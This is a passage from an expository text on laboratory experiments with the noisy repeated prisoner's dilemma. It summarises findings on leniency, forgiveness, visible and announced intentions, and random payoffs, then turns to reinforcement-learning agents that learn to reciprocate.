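In 17 of the 18 sessions, none of the first ten games ended before round 5, although with a 1/8 chance of ending after each round, about 41% of games should end within four rounds. The researchers had drawn the game lengths in advance and reused them. A player who noticed the lack of short games would have had more reason to cooperate early and defect late. One player wrote afterwards that they had defected towards the end because games seemed to last 7 to 10 rounds. In their online appendix, Fudenberg and colleagues checked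 whether players in general became more likely to defect in late rounds as the session went on, and found no sign of it.

### Cooperation, leniency and forgiveness

Players changed their behaviour as they gained experience, so the main results come from the last four games of each session. The first four columns of figures are for games with an error rate of 1/8.

| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 (errors 1/16) | 4 (no errors) |
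|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 54% | 75% | 79% | 76% | 87% | 83% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% | 82% | 78% |
| Leniency | 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% | 77% | 42% |
| Forgiveness | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 19% |

(The text of the 2012 working paper puts leniency at the lowest ratio at 17%, but its table gives 29%, and so do the online appendix and Rand and colleagues' later paper.)

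People cooperated least at a ratio of 1.5, the only one at which no cooperative equilibrium exists. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that people tend to cooperate in noisy games when an equilibrium supports it. But only one treatment lacked such an equilibrium, and its players also had the least to gain from cooperating. First-round cooperation does seem to jump once a cooperative equilibrium exists, rising by 21 percentage points between ratios of 1.5 and 2 and hardly at all after that. Overall cooperation rose more gradually, by 17 points between ratios of 1.5 and 2 and by another 12 between 2 and 2.5, although the second increase was only marginally significant.

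In experiments without errors, a stricter test has predicted cooperation well. It asks whether tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection against a partner who is equally likely to be playing either. With an error rate of 1/8, the expected points per game are:

| | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.6 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Constant defection | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

By this test, cooperation should jump between ratios of 2 and 2.5. The larger jump came earlier, so the researchers judge the test to have limited value in noisy games. But a ratio of 2 is almost a tie, with a difference of 0.1 points a game that a player could hardly notice. The result is stronger evidence against a sharp threshold than against the idea that people weigh what they could lose if their partner is a defector.

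At a ratio of 2, players were already about as lenient toward a first defection as they were at 4, but they were less forgiving. Once they had started punishing, they returned to cooperation only 18% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the two higher ratios.

### Why rarer errors did not make people stricter

Players were more lenient and more forgiving at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8. A defection is more likely to be deliberate when errors are rarer, so players should have been less willing to overlook one at the lower rate. Fudenberg and colleagues call the result surprising and leave it for future work.

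Part of the answer may be that the low-noise sessions also had fewer defectors. The researchers estimate that 11% of players in those sessions used a strategy that starts by defecting, compared with 23% at the higher error rate. By Bayes' rule, a first-round defection would then come from one of these players about 65% of the time at an error rate of 1/16 and 68% at 1/8. A player who knew these percentages would be almost equally suspicious in both cases. Mutual cooperation was also worth slightly more with fewer errors, at 5.6 points a round instead of 5.25. This would explain why leniency did not fall. The rise itself may be chance, since the difference in leniency was only marginally significant (p = 0.071) and the difference in forgiveness was not significant (p = 0.298).

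In the treatment without errors, players knew that every defection was deliberate, but they still overlooked the first one 42% of the time. Doubt about the partner's intentions cannot explain this leniency. Some people will give a partner a second chance even after an obvious attempt to exploit them, perhaps because they hope to restore a profitable relationship. Noise seems to make players more lenient, though the increase from 42% to 66% at an error rate of 1/8 narrowly missed the usual 5% level of significance.

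### Estimating strategies from moves

Fudenberg and colleagues inferred players' strategies from their moves, using a method that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had developed for games without errors. A cooperation rate alone does not show which rule a player is following, and asking players to write out a complete strategy in advance would have forced the researchers to decide how complicated it could be.

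The method starts with a list of candidate strategies. It assumes that each player follows one of them throughout the last four games, except for mental slips, which occur with probability β. These slips are separate from the errors that the computer introduces. The researchers could see the moves that players chose, so they didn't have to guess which defections the computer had caused.

Suppose Ana makes n choices in all, and m of them agree with what strategy s prescribes after the same history. The probability of her choices if she uses s is then

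(1 − β)^m β^(n − m).

In the eight-round example from the discussion of leniency, the partner's moves were C D C C D D C C. If Ana chose C C C C C C D C, her moves match tit-for-two-tats exactly. They differ from lenient Grim only in round 8, and from tit-for-tat in rounds 3 and 6. With β = 0.09, her choices are about ten times as likely under tit-for-two-tats as under lenient Grim, and about a hundred times as likely as under tit-for-tat. One game can therefore distinguish a lenient player from a strict one fairly well, but the evidence that Ana is forgiving comes only from round 8.

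The method gives each strategy a share of the population and averages the probability of Ana's choices across the strategies, weighted by those shares, rather than assigning her to her best match. It then multiplies the averages for all the players. The maximum likelihood estimates are the shares and the value of β that make all the observed choices most likely. To see how precise the shares were, the researchers drew 100 new samples from their original players, with replacement, and estimated the shares again each time.

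They also tried the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, and the estimated shares were close to the true ones. That test was easier than the real task because the simulated players made almost no mental slips, whereas the estimates for the four main treatments imply that real players slipped in about 9% to 12% of their choices.

### What people played

Of 20 candidate strategies, 11 had a share clearly above zero in at least one of the main treatments. The next table groups them. "Lenient and forgiving" covers tit-for-two-tats, a version that waits for three defections before retaliating, and one that answers two defections in a row with two of its own. "Lenient Grim" defects permanently after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. "Strict" covers ordinary Grim and a rule that answers every defection with two of its own.

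| Estimated share of players, by benefit-cost ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 (errors 1/16) | 4 (no errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% | 5% | 7% |
| Defect first, then tit-for-tat | 14% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 9% |
| Strict | 20% | 14% | 13% | 7% | 3% | 30% |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Lenient Grim | 12% | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 16% |
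| Lenient and forgiving | 6% | 14% | 33% | 41% | 74% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 24% |

Most players were lenient whenever there was noise and a cooperative equilibrium. Lenient players also became more forgiving as cooperation became more valuable. At a ratio of 2, most of them gave up on a partner for good once they lost patience, but at 4 most were willing to return to cooperation. The estimated shares of individual strategies are imprecise. For example, an estimated 20% of players used tit-for-two-tats at a ratio of 4, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. The games also lasted only about eight rounds, which left little time to see whether a punishment would end, so the lenient Grim group may include people who would have relented after three or four rounds.

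Nobody seems to have used win-stay, lose-shift in the four main treatments, although it is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4 and did well in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Fudenberg and colleagues had expected people to find it odd to cooperate right after both players defected, as the strategy requires. They also calculate that win-stay, lose-shift would have earned about 15% less at that ratio than the best strategy in use.

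A player who forgives at random, as in generous tit-for-tat, could easily be mistaken for one who waits for a second or third defection. When Fudenberg and colleagues added nine versions of generous tit-for-tat to the list of strategies, these accounted for between 10% and 19% of players in the three treatments with cooperative equilibria. The lenient strategies that count defections still accounted for between 43% and 57%, so most of the leniency came from players remembering more than one round.

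Other experiments suggest that this depends on what players can see. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 76% of players used strategies that look back at most one round when there was no noise, compared with 33% when there was. Most of the noise-free data came from earlier experiments with shorter games, which gave players less history to use. The researchers also cite a 2009 experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players saw only a noisy number that reflected both moves. Players could not tell from a low number who had defected, so they could not play tit-for-tat, and those with noisy signals mostly reacted to the last round alone.

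### Did leniency and forgiveness pay?

The title *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* also implies that lenient and forgiving strategies earn the most. To test this, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated games between every pair of strategies and weighted the results by each strategy's estimated share. The table gives the expected points per game against a partner drawn from each treatment with an error rate of 1/8.

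| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Lenient Grim, two rounds | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Lenient Grim, three rounds | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Two defections for two | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
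| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection did best and leniency lowered earnings. At each higher ratio, the best strategy that people actually used was lenient. Players' actual earnings were consistent with this. Players whose moves best fitted constant defection earned 0.11 points a round more than the others at a ratio of 1.5, about the same at 2, and 0.91 points less at 4.

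The case for forgiveness is weaker. At a ratio of 2, the best strategy in use was the two-round version of lenient Grim, which never forgives. At 2.5, the three-round version was within half a per cent of the best. A forgiving strategy beat the three-round version by more than that only at 4, where the lead was 1.5%. One reason is that lenient Grim seldom starts punishing a cooperator, so its lack of forgiveness seldom matters. If both players mean to cooperate, the chance that three given consecutive rounds all contain an accident is about 1.3%, and the game usually ends before this happens.

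Leniency also had little advantage over tit-for-tat, which earned within 1% of the best strategy in use at a ratio of 2.5 and within about 2% at 4. Most of a tit-for-tat player's partners in these sessions let the first retaliation pass, so no cycle of retaliation started. Tit-for-tat players benefited from their partners' patience and would have done worse if everyone had played tit-for-tat.

A strategy can earn more than any other in use and still be easy to exploit. Tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any treatment, because alternating between defection and cooperation does better against it. Even against the actual players at a ratio of 4, someone who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.73 points, slightly more than the 29.67 from tit-for-two-tats. At a ratio of 2, the best strategy of this kind would have earned over 5% more than the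 best one in use. Almost nobody played this way. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that opening with a defection goes against people's intuitions about how to cooperate, and that ten games were too few to discover a small advantage.

Noise can also make leniency safer. Without errors, a player who faces the two-round version of lenient Grim can defect in the first round at no risk, and at a ratio of 4 this raises the expected total from 48 points to 50. With an error rate of 1/8, one more bad round after that defection would start permanent conflict, and there is a 23% chance that an error causes one in the next round. Defecting first then lowers the expected total from 34.1 points to 32.9. At this ratio, the two-round version is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%, but not without errors.

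### What players said they were doing

After the games, many players described their strategies in answers that Fudenberg and colleagues reprint. The descriptions were voluntary and written from memory, but several fit the estimates well. One player at a ratio of 2.5 ignored a single defection, but after two in a row would "assume he is a selfish jerk" and defect for the rest of the game. Another, at a ratio of 1.5, had noticed the tit-for-tat echo and tried to break it by cooperating after a defection.

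Other answers describe strategies that were not among the candidates. A player at a ratio of 4 described cooperating after an accidental defection to "make it up to the other person", which is the idea behind contrite tit-for-tat. A contrite player cooperates after being punished, and the method could misclassify this as leniency. The simpler measure in the first table avoids this problem because it counts only cases in which the player had not yet defected.

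A few players tried to pass off deliberate defections as accidents. One, at a ratio of 2, would "slip in a few B's" during a run of cooperation. Another, in the treatment with an error rate of 1/16, defected about every fourth round and relied on the partner to blame the computer. The method has no category for such players, so it would classify someone who usually plays tit-for-two-tats but occasionally cheats as a tit-for-two-tats player who makes mental slips. At a ratio of 4, the estimated rate of slips was about 9% with an error rate of 1/8 and about 5% without errors. Disguised defections may explain some of that difference, but a noisy game is also harder to follow.

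### Why some people kept defecting

At a ratio of 4, constant defection earned 29% less than tit-for-two-tats, yet 16% of players in that treatment defected in more than 85% of their rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues think these people never learned that they could have earned more by cooperating. If you expect everyone else to defect regardless of what you do, defecting is your best reply, and if you never try cooperating, you never see how others would respond. Noise makes the mistake harder to correct, because a partner's cooperation may be an accident.

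Most people learned a little from their partners. Across the treatments with an error rate of 1/8, players started by cooperating 72% of the time if their previous partner had done so, and 65% of the time otherwise. The persistent defectors did not respond to how their previous partner had started.

Generosity does not seem to explain who was lenient. At the end of each session, players decided how much money to give a stranger. Those who gave more were no more likely to overlook a first defection, and in the treatments with cooperative equilibria they were no more likely to cooperate overall. The researchers conclude that people were lenient mainly because they expected to earn more that way. But the giving decision involved no partner whom players might have misjudged, so it may not measure the goodwill that leads someone to excuse a possible accident.

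### A replication and an experiment with programmed partners

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. They published their analysis plans beforehand and recruited enough people to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Eleven of the 18 replications found a significant effect in the original direction, including the replication of Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment. Anna Dreber was an author of both papers. The replication tested only for the original effect and its direction, so it does not confirm the estimated share of each strategy or the small differences in what the strategies earned.

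Those differences also come from simulations, and people chose their own strategies, so the lenient players may have differed from the others in other ways. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting how lenient the partner is. Rand and colleagues mention such an experiment, published in 2002 by Paul Van Lange and two co-authors. Participants believed they were playing with other people, but their partners were computer programs, some of which followed tit-for-tat and others a more lenient rule. Errors occurred, and players chose how much to cooperate instead of choosing between two moves. If participants are randomly assigned to the programs, a difference in how much they cooperate can be attributed to the partner's rule.

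## What changes when people can see or announce intentions

An experimenter can let people play as they like and vary what they learn about each other, instead of setting the rule a partner follows. Rand and colleagues compared games without errors, noisy games in which players saw only the move their partner ended up making, and noisy games in which they also saw the move their partner had intended.

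### Seeing the choice behind the move

The error rate in the noisy games was again 1/8, and the benefit-cost ratio was either 1.5 or 4. The table shows how often players chose to cooperate in the last four games of a session.

| | Ratio 1.5: round 1 | Ratio 1.5: all rounds | Ratio 4: round 1 | Ratio 4: all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 54% | 32% | 76% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions shown | 75% | 60% | 86% | 75% |
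| No errors | 73% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

Showing intentions raised overall cooperation at both ratios, to about the level of games without errors. (The 11-point lead over error-free games at a ratio of 1.5 is not statistically significant.)

The increase at a ratio of 4 is the better evidence that players cooperate less because they misread accidents. At 1.5, showing intentions also creates cooperative equilibria that don't exist when intentions are hidden, so players had another reason to cooperate besides being protected against misreading. Of the 28-point gap at that ratio, 21 points were already there in round 1, before any accident. First-round cooperation rose over the session when players could see intentions and when there were no errors, but hardly changed when intentions were hidden. Players who could see intentions may have learned from earlier partners that it was worth cooperating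 from the start.

Differences between the two groups of players could explain part of the gap, because Rand and colleagues did not randomly assign people to hidden or shown intentions. Of the 338 players, 210 came from Fudenberg and colleagues' earlier sessions, including everyone who played with hidden intentions. Rand and colleagues recruited the other 128 later, in the same way.

Players' moves after an accident are more direct evidence. When the partner's realised move differed from their chosen move, the player's next move matched the chosen one 82% of the time. The figure was 85% after excluding players who cooperated in fewer than a quarter of their decisions, so persistent defectors did not produce this result.

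Theory also supports this, since players in the best equilibrium ignore accidents altogether. People rely more on outcomes when they meet only once. Rand and colleagues cite a one-shot experiment by Fiery Cushman and others (2009) in which nobody responded to intentions alone, 37% responded only to outcomes and 47% responded to both. They suggest that people who return good or bad treatment in one-shot games are applying a habit learned in repeated games, where it helps to judge intentions.

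### Punitive and tolerant players

Rand and colleagues estimated that 19% of players at each ratio used strategies that depended on both the choice and the outcome. The table compares how these players and someone who looks only at intentions would classify Ana's move.

| Ana chooses | Move that takes effect | Intentions only | Punitive | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |
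| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperation | Defection | Cooperation |
| Defect | Cooperate | Defection | Defection | Cooperation |
| Defect | Defect | Defection | Defection | Defection |

At a ratio of 1.5, about 15% of players were punitive, meaning they held an accidental defection against a partner even though they knew it was an accident. At a ratio of 4, about 19% were tolerant, meaning they let a deliberate defection pass if it had accidentally turned into cooperation.

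The evidence for punitive players is stronger. At a ratio of 1.5, people whose partner had meant to cooperate were clearly less likely to cooperate in the next round if the partner's move had misfired. At a ratio of 4, people whose partner had meant to defect cooperated 36% of the time if the move misfired and 28% if it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tolerance makes some sense when cooperation is valuable, because a lucky accident is an opportunity to show goodwill. Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for punitiveness. Some players may dislike earning less than their partner, whatever the reason, and they risk little by acting on this when there isn't much cooperation to lose. Or Ben may worry that Ana will start defecting first because she expects him to misinterpret her accident. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

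Being punitive also lowered earnings slightly. The punitive strategy that people used defected only after two bad rounds in a row, which a partner who always meant to cooperate would trigger in about one eight-round game in ten. Its expected earnings were 5.2 points a game, compared with 5.5 for the best strategies, and the tolerant strategy earned 37.5 points compared with 37.7. Neither difference is statistically significant, so players had little reason to change. The estimated share of players who considered both choices and outcomes rose during the session, from 9% to 19% at the lower ratio and from 4% to 19% at the higher one.

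### Why strategies became simpler

Players who can see intentions don't need a long memory to tell accidents from persistent defection. Rand and colleagues estimated the share of strategies that look back at most one round, among those that cooperate at least some of the time and don't open with a defection. This share was 43% at both ratios when intentions were hidden, and 74% and 81% when they were shown, about the same as without errors.

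At a ratio of 4, players also chose faster when they had less to work out. A typical decision took about 1.4 seconds without errors, 1.5 when intentions were shown and 1.8 when they were hidden. Decision times did not follow this order at a ratio of 1.5.

At a ratio of 4, players overlooked a first defection 66% of the time when intentions were hidden, and still did so 55% of the time when they could see that the partner had chosen to defect. Uncertainty about intentions therefore explains only part of their leniency, as the 42% leniency in games without errors also suggests.

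Forgiveness fell more sharply. At that ratio, players who had started punishing returned to cooperation 30% of the time when intentions were hidden, but only 17% when they were shown. These figures come from a table in the paper's appendix, though the text there describes the opposite pattern. A player who can't see intentions may suspect that the conflict began with an accident and try cooperating again, while someone who saw the partner choose to defect has less reason to cooperate again.

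### Announcing intentions

Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about intentions from what others say. Arechar and colleagues ran their experiment with 312 people in Nottingham, with the same error rate and continuation probability. In half of the sessions, players had to announce each choice to their partner, but they could lie.

| | Ratio 1.5: no messages | Ratio 1.5: messages | Ratio 2: no messages | Ratio 2: messages |
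|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 39% | 28% | 47% | 60% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 25% | 21% | 33% | 44% |

Messages increased cooperation at a ratio of 2, where cooperative equilibria exist even when intentions are hidden. At a ratio of 1.5, where no such equilibria exist, messages seem to have reduced cooperation. The paper's abstract reports this reduction as a finding, but the drop was not significant for overall cooperation (p = 0.313) and only marginally significant for first-round cooperation (p = 0.063), so it is safer to conclude that messages did not help at that ratio.

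Most messages were true, with 68% true at a ratio of 1.5 and 78% at 2. Almost everyone lied at least once, nearly always by defecting and claiming to have cooperated. Players who chose to defect admitted it about 60% of the time at either ratio, so the higher honesty at 2 came from people cooperating more and having fewer defections to hide.

The messages were less reliable as excuses than these averages suggest. Suppose Ben sees Ana defect and reads that she chose to cooperate. Such a message was true 24% of the time at a ratio of 2, and only 8% of the time at 1.5. Most true messages accompanied successful cooperation or admitted a defection, so they weren't excuses. Still, a defection with an excuse was roughly twice as likely to be an accident as defections overall. Given how often people chose to cooperate, only about 10% of all realised defections were accidents at a ratio of 2, and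 about 4% at 1.5.

Players took the partner's record into account. The table shows how often they chose to cooperate, and honestly announced it, after their partner defected.

| Partner's previous two rounds | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated and said so, then defected with an excuse | 31% | 52% |
| Cooperated and said so, then admitted defecting | 14% | 29% |
| Defected with an excuse twice | 7% | 16% |

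Players were much more likely to overlook a defection if their partner gave an excuse, but a second excuse in a row rarely worked. Across all cases where the partner's message and realised move disagreed, the player's next move matched the message only 34% of the time. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, players who were shown their partner's intention followed it in 82% of comparable cases.

Players also became more willing to admit defections as a game went on. They admitted fewer than half of their first defections in a game. They became more honest mainly after their partner had defected and admitted it, perhaps because they wanted to make clear that they were retaliating. Players can therefore use an announcement to show that a defection is a punishment, as well as to excuse an accidental one.

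### Who gained from honesty

At a ratio of 1.5, players who usually opened by defecting while claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43 points a round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. At a ratio of 2, players who usually opened by cooperating and truthfully saying so earned 0.95 points, compared with 0.85 for everyone else.

An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016), examines games at the higher ratio in which a partner opened with a defection and an excuse. When the excuse was false, players who always opened with honest cooperation earned 0.19 points a round, compared with 0.37 for most other players. When it was true, they earned 1.28 points, compared with 0.98. They made up the points they lost to liars when they played honest partners who had defected by accident. Their figures come from only 33 games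 with false excuses and 20 with true ones.

Many people who always defected admitted it, even when they could expect to earn more by lying. Arechar and colleagues estimate that, at a ratio of 1.5, 41% of players always defected and said so, while 20% always defected but claimed to cooperate. The researchers suggest that people find lying unpleasant, or that the honest defectors never discovered how much more they could earn by lying.

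These shares are rough. The researchers started with 1,713 possible strategies for games with messages, and the five they kept still failed to predict 26% to 30% of choices. The shares also depend on how the researchers selected the strategies. For the games without messages at a ratio of 1.5, the share of constant defectors was 40% in the 2016 version and 63% in the published one, although the data were the same.

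Arechar and colleagues think messages helped at a ratio of 2 because cooperation was a good choice there if enough others cooperated, and mostly honest messages made it less risky to start. At 1.5, defecting paid better, so a claim to have cooperated was hard to believe, and messages may only have made players more suspicious.

This may also explain why showing intentions raised cooperation by 28 points at a ratio of 1.5, while announcing them did not raise it. A player who sees the partner's intended choice can rely on it, even if the partner would like to hide it. But the two experiments used different groups of people. At a ratio of 2 with no messages, players in Nottingham cooperated in 33% of rounds, compared with 49% in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment at Harvard. The Nottingham games also varied more in length. Players in a less cooperative group have less reason to believe an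 excuse, so the gap between seeing and announcing might be smaller in a more cooperative group.

### Talking before a game

Arechar and colleagues let players report only the choice they had just made, but in other experiments players could chat freely and make plans. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that when people talked only before a noisy game started, they cooperated at a high rate in the first round, but cooperation then fell steadily. It remained stable under noise only when players could talk before every round. Ben can learn what Ana intends to do from an agreement made at the start, but the agreement doesn't help him interpret a defection in round 4.

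Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, let players chat for two minutes before each game and then varied what they could learn from the noisy signals. Both players saw a signal of each move, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. The signal of the partner's move also determined a player's earnings, so the earnings gave no further information about what the partner had done.

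In one condition, the two signals were independent. If Ana and Ben both cooperated, they would see at least one false defection in 36% of rounds. In the other, the signals were always identical if the players had chosen the same move, and independent if they hadn't. Two cooperators might both appear to defect, but their signals would never differ. So if Ana cooperated and the signals differed, she knew that Ben had defected. A lone defection produced different signals 68% of the time.

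In theory, cooperation is much easier to sustain when signals are correlated. A cooperative equilibrium then requires a continuation probability of at least 0.54, compared with 0.81 when signals are independent. The experimenters set the probability at 0.8, just below the threshold for independent signals.

More than half of the players with correlated signals understood the correlation and used it, but they did not cooperate more than players with independent signals. Most of those who used the correlation played a version of Grim, defecting for the rest of the game once the signals differed. Players with independent signals could never be sure that a partner had defected, and were more lenient.

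Two cooperators could never trigger this version of Grim by accident, so the punishments followed real defections. Better information kept players from mistaking accidents for defections, but it also made them surer when a defection was real, and they responded with permanent punishment. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showing intentions raised cooperation, although it also made players less lenient at a ratio of 4. Chat may explain the difference. If it had already persuaded most people in both of Bao and colleagues' conditions to start by cooperating, better information had less room to raise cooperation. Neither experiment tested this, because chat was available in every game of Bao and colleagues' experiment and in none of Rand and colleagues'.

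### Public and private signals

Bao and colleagues' players always saw the same two signals. With private monitoring, Ben doesn't know what Ana saw, so he can't tell whether she defected because of a false report about him.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared perfect information, noisy public signals and noisy private signals while keeping the expected payoffs the same. People sustained cooperation in all three conditions. With either kind of noise, they used more complex and more lenient strategies than with perfect information, which limited the damage from the noise. Fudenberg and colleagues likewise found that leniency and memory increased with execution errors. The results also show that cooperation can survive the disputes over who defected first that theory predicts under private monitoring, if players leave some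 apparent defections unpunished.

More accurate signals do not necessarily make people more forgiving, although they reduce retaliation in an equilibrium where both players use generous tit-for-tat. When signals are private, this equilibrium requires Ben to set q at its largest safe value, which leaves Ana indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At a benefit-cost ratio of 4 and a continuation probability of 7/8, he retaliates against 38% of defection signals if one signal in eight is wrong, and 33% if one in sixteen is. A more accurate signal ties Ben's response more closely to Ana's move, so less frequent retaliation gives her the same incentive.

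Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2020), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, found the opposite of the equilibrium pattern. Many of their players seemed to use generous tit-for-tat, but they retaliated more when signals were more accurate. Players would behave this way if they were judging whether their partner had really defected, because a more accurate signal is stronger evidence of defection. The equilibrium level of retaliation depends instead on how much punishment is needed to discourage defection.

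The behavior of players in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment does not fit either account well. They were most lenient at the lower of the two error rates and least lenient when there were no errors. But both players in each game always saw the same moves, so the experiment did not test private signals.

### Visible moves and random payoffs

Noise can reduce cooperation even when players see each other's moves accurately. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) showed people their partner's actual moves but made some of their earnings random. Each of the 198 participants played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game.

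In the fixed-payoff condition, players earned 10.5 cents each if both cooperated and 7.5 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 17.5 cents and the cooperator half a cent. In the random-payoff condition, each amount in cents became a percentage chance of winning a dollar, so two cooperators each had a 10.5% chance. Each player had a separate draw, and expected earnings were the same as in the fixed-payoff condition.

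| | Round 1, first game | Round 1, last game | Round 10, first game | Round 10, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payoffs | 61% | 93% | 22% | 7% |
| Fixed payoffs, with irrelevant draws | 61% | 92% | 26% | 4% |
| Random payoffs | 40% | 48% | 40% | 10% |

With fixed payoffs, people learned to cooperate early in a game and defect near its known end. With random payoffs, first-round cooperation hardly increased. Part of the gap was there from the very first round. However, one random-payoff session started at 50% cooperation, the same as two fixed-payoff sessions, and still did not improve.

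The condition with irrelevant draws rules out the explanation that players treat any lottery result as a cue for when to cooperate. Players in that condition saw the results of similar lotteries that did not affect their pay, and they ignored them. Players with random payoffs, however, responded to their own luck. After both players had cooperated, they cooperated again 83% of the time if they had won the dollar and 68% if they hadn't, although they could learn nothing about their partner from losing.

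Players could learn little from experience in this game. A player counting wins would need roughly 1,400 rounds of each outcome to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10.5% and a 7.5% chance of winning, and the whole session lasted 200 rounds. Players could read the chances on the screen, but many seem to have responded to what they won. This also hurt their partners, because people who are slow to learn to cooperate give others less reason to try it.

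A second experiment supports the idea that random payoffs slow learning in general. Another 172 people played 200 single rounds, changing partners each time, so defecting always paid more. Cooperation fell to about 10% after 20 rounds with fixed payoffs, but took 180 rounds to fall that far with random ones. Random payoffs therefore increased cooperation where people were learning to defect and reduced it where they were learning to cooperate. If players had simply disliked the risk of cooperating, random payoffs should have reduced cooperation in both cases.

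Rand and colleagues found no such slowdown when they showed intentions. First-round cooperation rose about as fast as it did without errors, even though accidents still made payoffs unpredictable. They also reanalysed Bereby-Meyer and Roth's data, using the trend over all 20 games instead of comparing the first with the last. Learning was still slower with random payoffs than with ordinary fixed payoffs, but it was no longer significantly slower than in the condition with irrelevant draws. In that condition, most of the improvement came in the first three games.

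The designs differ in several ways that could matter. An execution error changes both players' payoffs, whereas Bereby-Meyer and Roth's lotteries could reward one cooperator and not the other. Their games also had a known last round. Rand and colleagues suspected that the wording mattered too, so they asked 96 people online to judge a bad outcome that followed a cooperative choice. One group read that the computer had changed the move, and the other read that the player had picked an option with uncertain results. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the outcome less intentional (2.27 compared with 3.33). The chances were the same in both descriptions, so how an experimenter explains the noise can affect how much people blame a player for an accident. Whether it also affects how fast people learn to cooperate is untested, because these participants made one judgement and never played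 the repeated game.

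## Reinforcement-learning agents that cannot see intended moves

Bereby-Meyer and Roth's players learned slowly when luck affected their earnings. A reinforcement-learning agent faces the same difficulty, because it starts without a strategy and changes its behaviour only in response to the rewards it receives. These agents learn while they play, unlike the finished programs that Harper and colleagues selected by their tournament scores. Some of them come to punish and forgive, although they never find out which moves their partner intended.

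### What a learner needs before it can reciprocate

Suppose Ana is an agent that uses Q-learning, one of the simplest methods. She keeps a table with an entry for each move in each situation, which estimates how much she will earn from then on if she makes that move. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the rule for updating an entry after each round:

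new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how much a single round can change the estimate. The discount factor γ is the weight on future rewards and has the same role as the continuation probability δ.

Ana's memory determines which situations she can tell apart. With no memory there is only one, so she has to treat a partner who has just defected like one who has just cooperated. If she remembers both players' last moves, there are four, which is enough to retaliate and to forgive. Tit-for-two-tats requires two rounds of memory, which gives her 16 situations to learn about. For two rounds, Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium*, counts 65,536 possible rules that do not randomise, compared with 16 such rules for one round.

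She also has to value the future, since defecting always earns more in the current round. Mahadew and Shock varied how far ahead their agents planned when playing tit-for-tat. The table gives the average points per round for their baseline agent, which has no concept of intention. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Error rate | Plans one round ahead | Plans three rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 2.96 |
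| 0.10 | 1.61 | 2.61 |
| 0.35 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The short-sighted agent defected, and tit-for-tat defected in return. At an error rate of 0.35, planning ahead no longer helped, because tit-for-tat's replies depended so little on the agent's choices. Constant defection earns about 2.31 points at that rate, compared with about 2.18 for constant cooperation.

Finally, the partner has to respond to Ana's moves. Against someone who always defects, or always cooperates, Ana does best to defect whatever she remembers. A partner who is also learning is harder to deal with, because they may no longer respond as Ana has learned to expect. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent can treat its partner as part of a stable environment only while the partner's strategy stays fixed.

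### The value of cooperating after a defection

Suppose 90% of Ana's partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, with b = 8, c = 2 and δ = 7/8. Ana has always chosen to cooperate so far, but she remembers only the last round. In that round she cooperated, as she intended, and her partner defected. Should she cooperate again?

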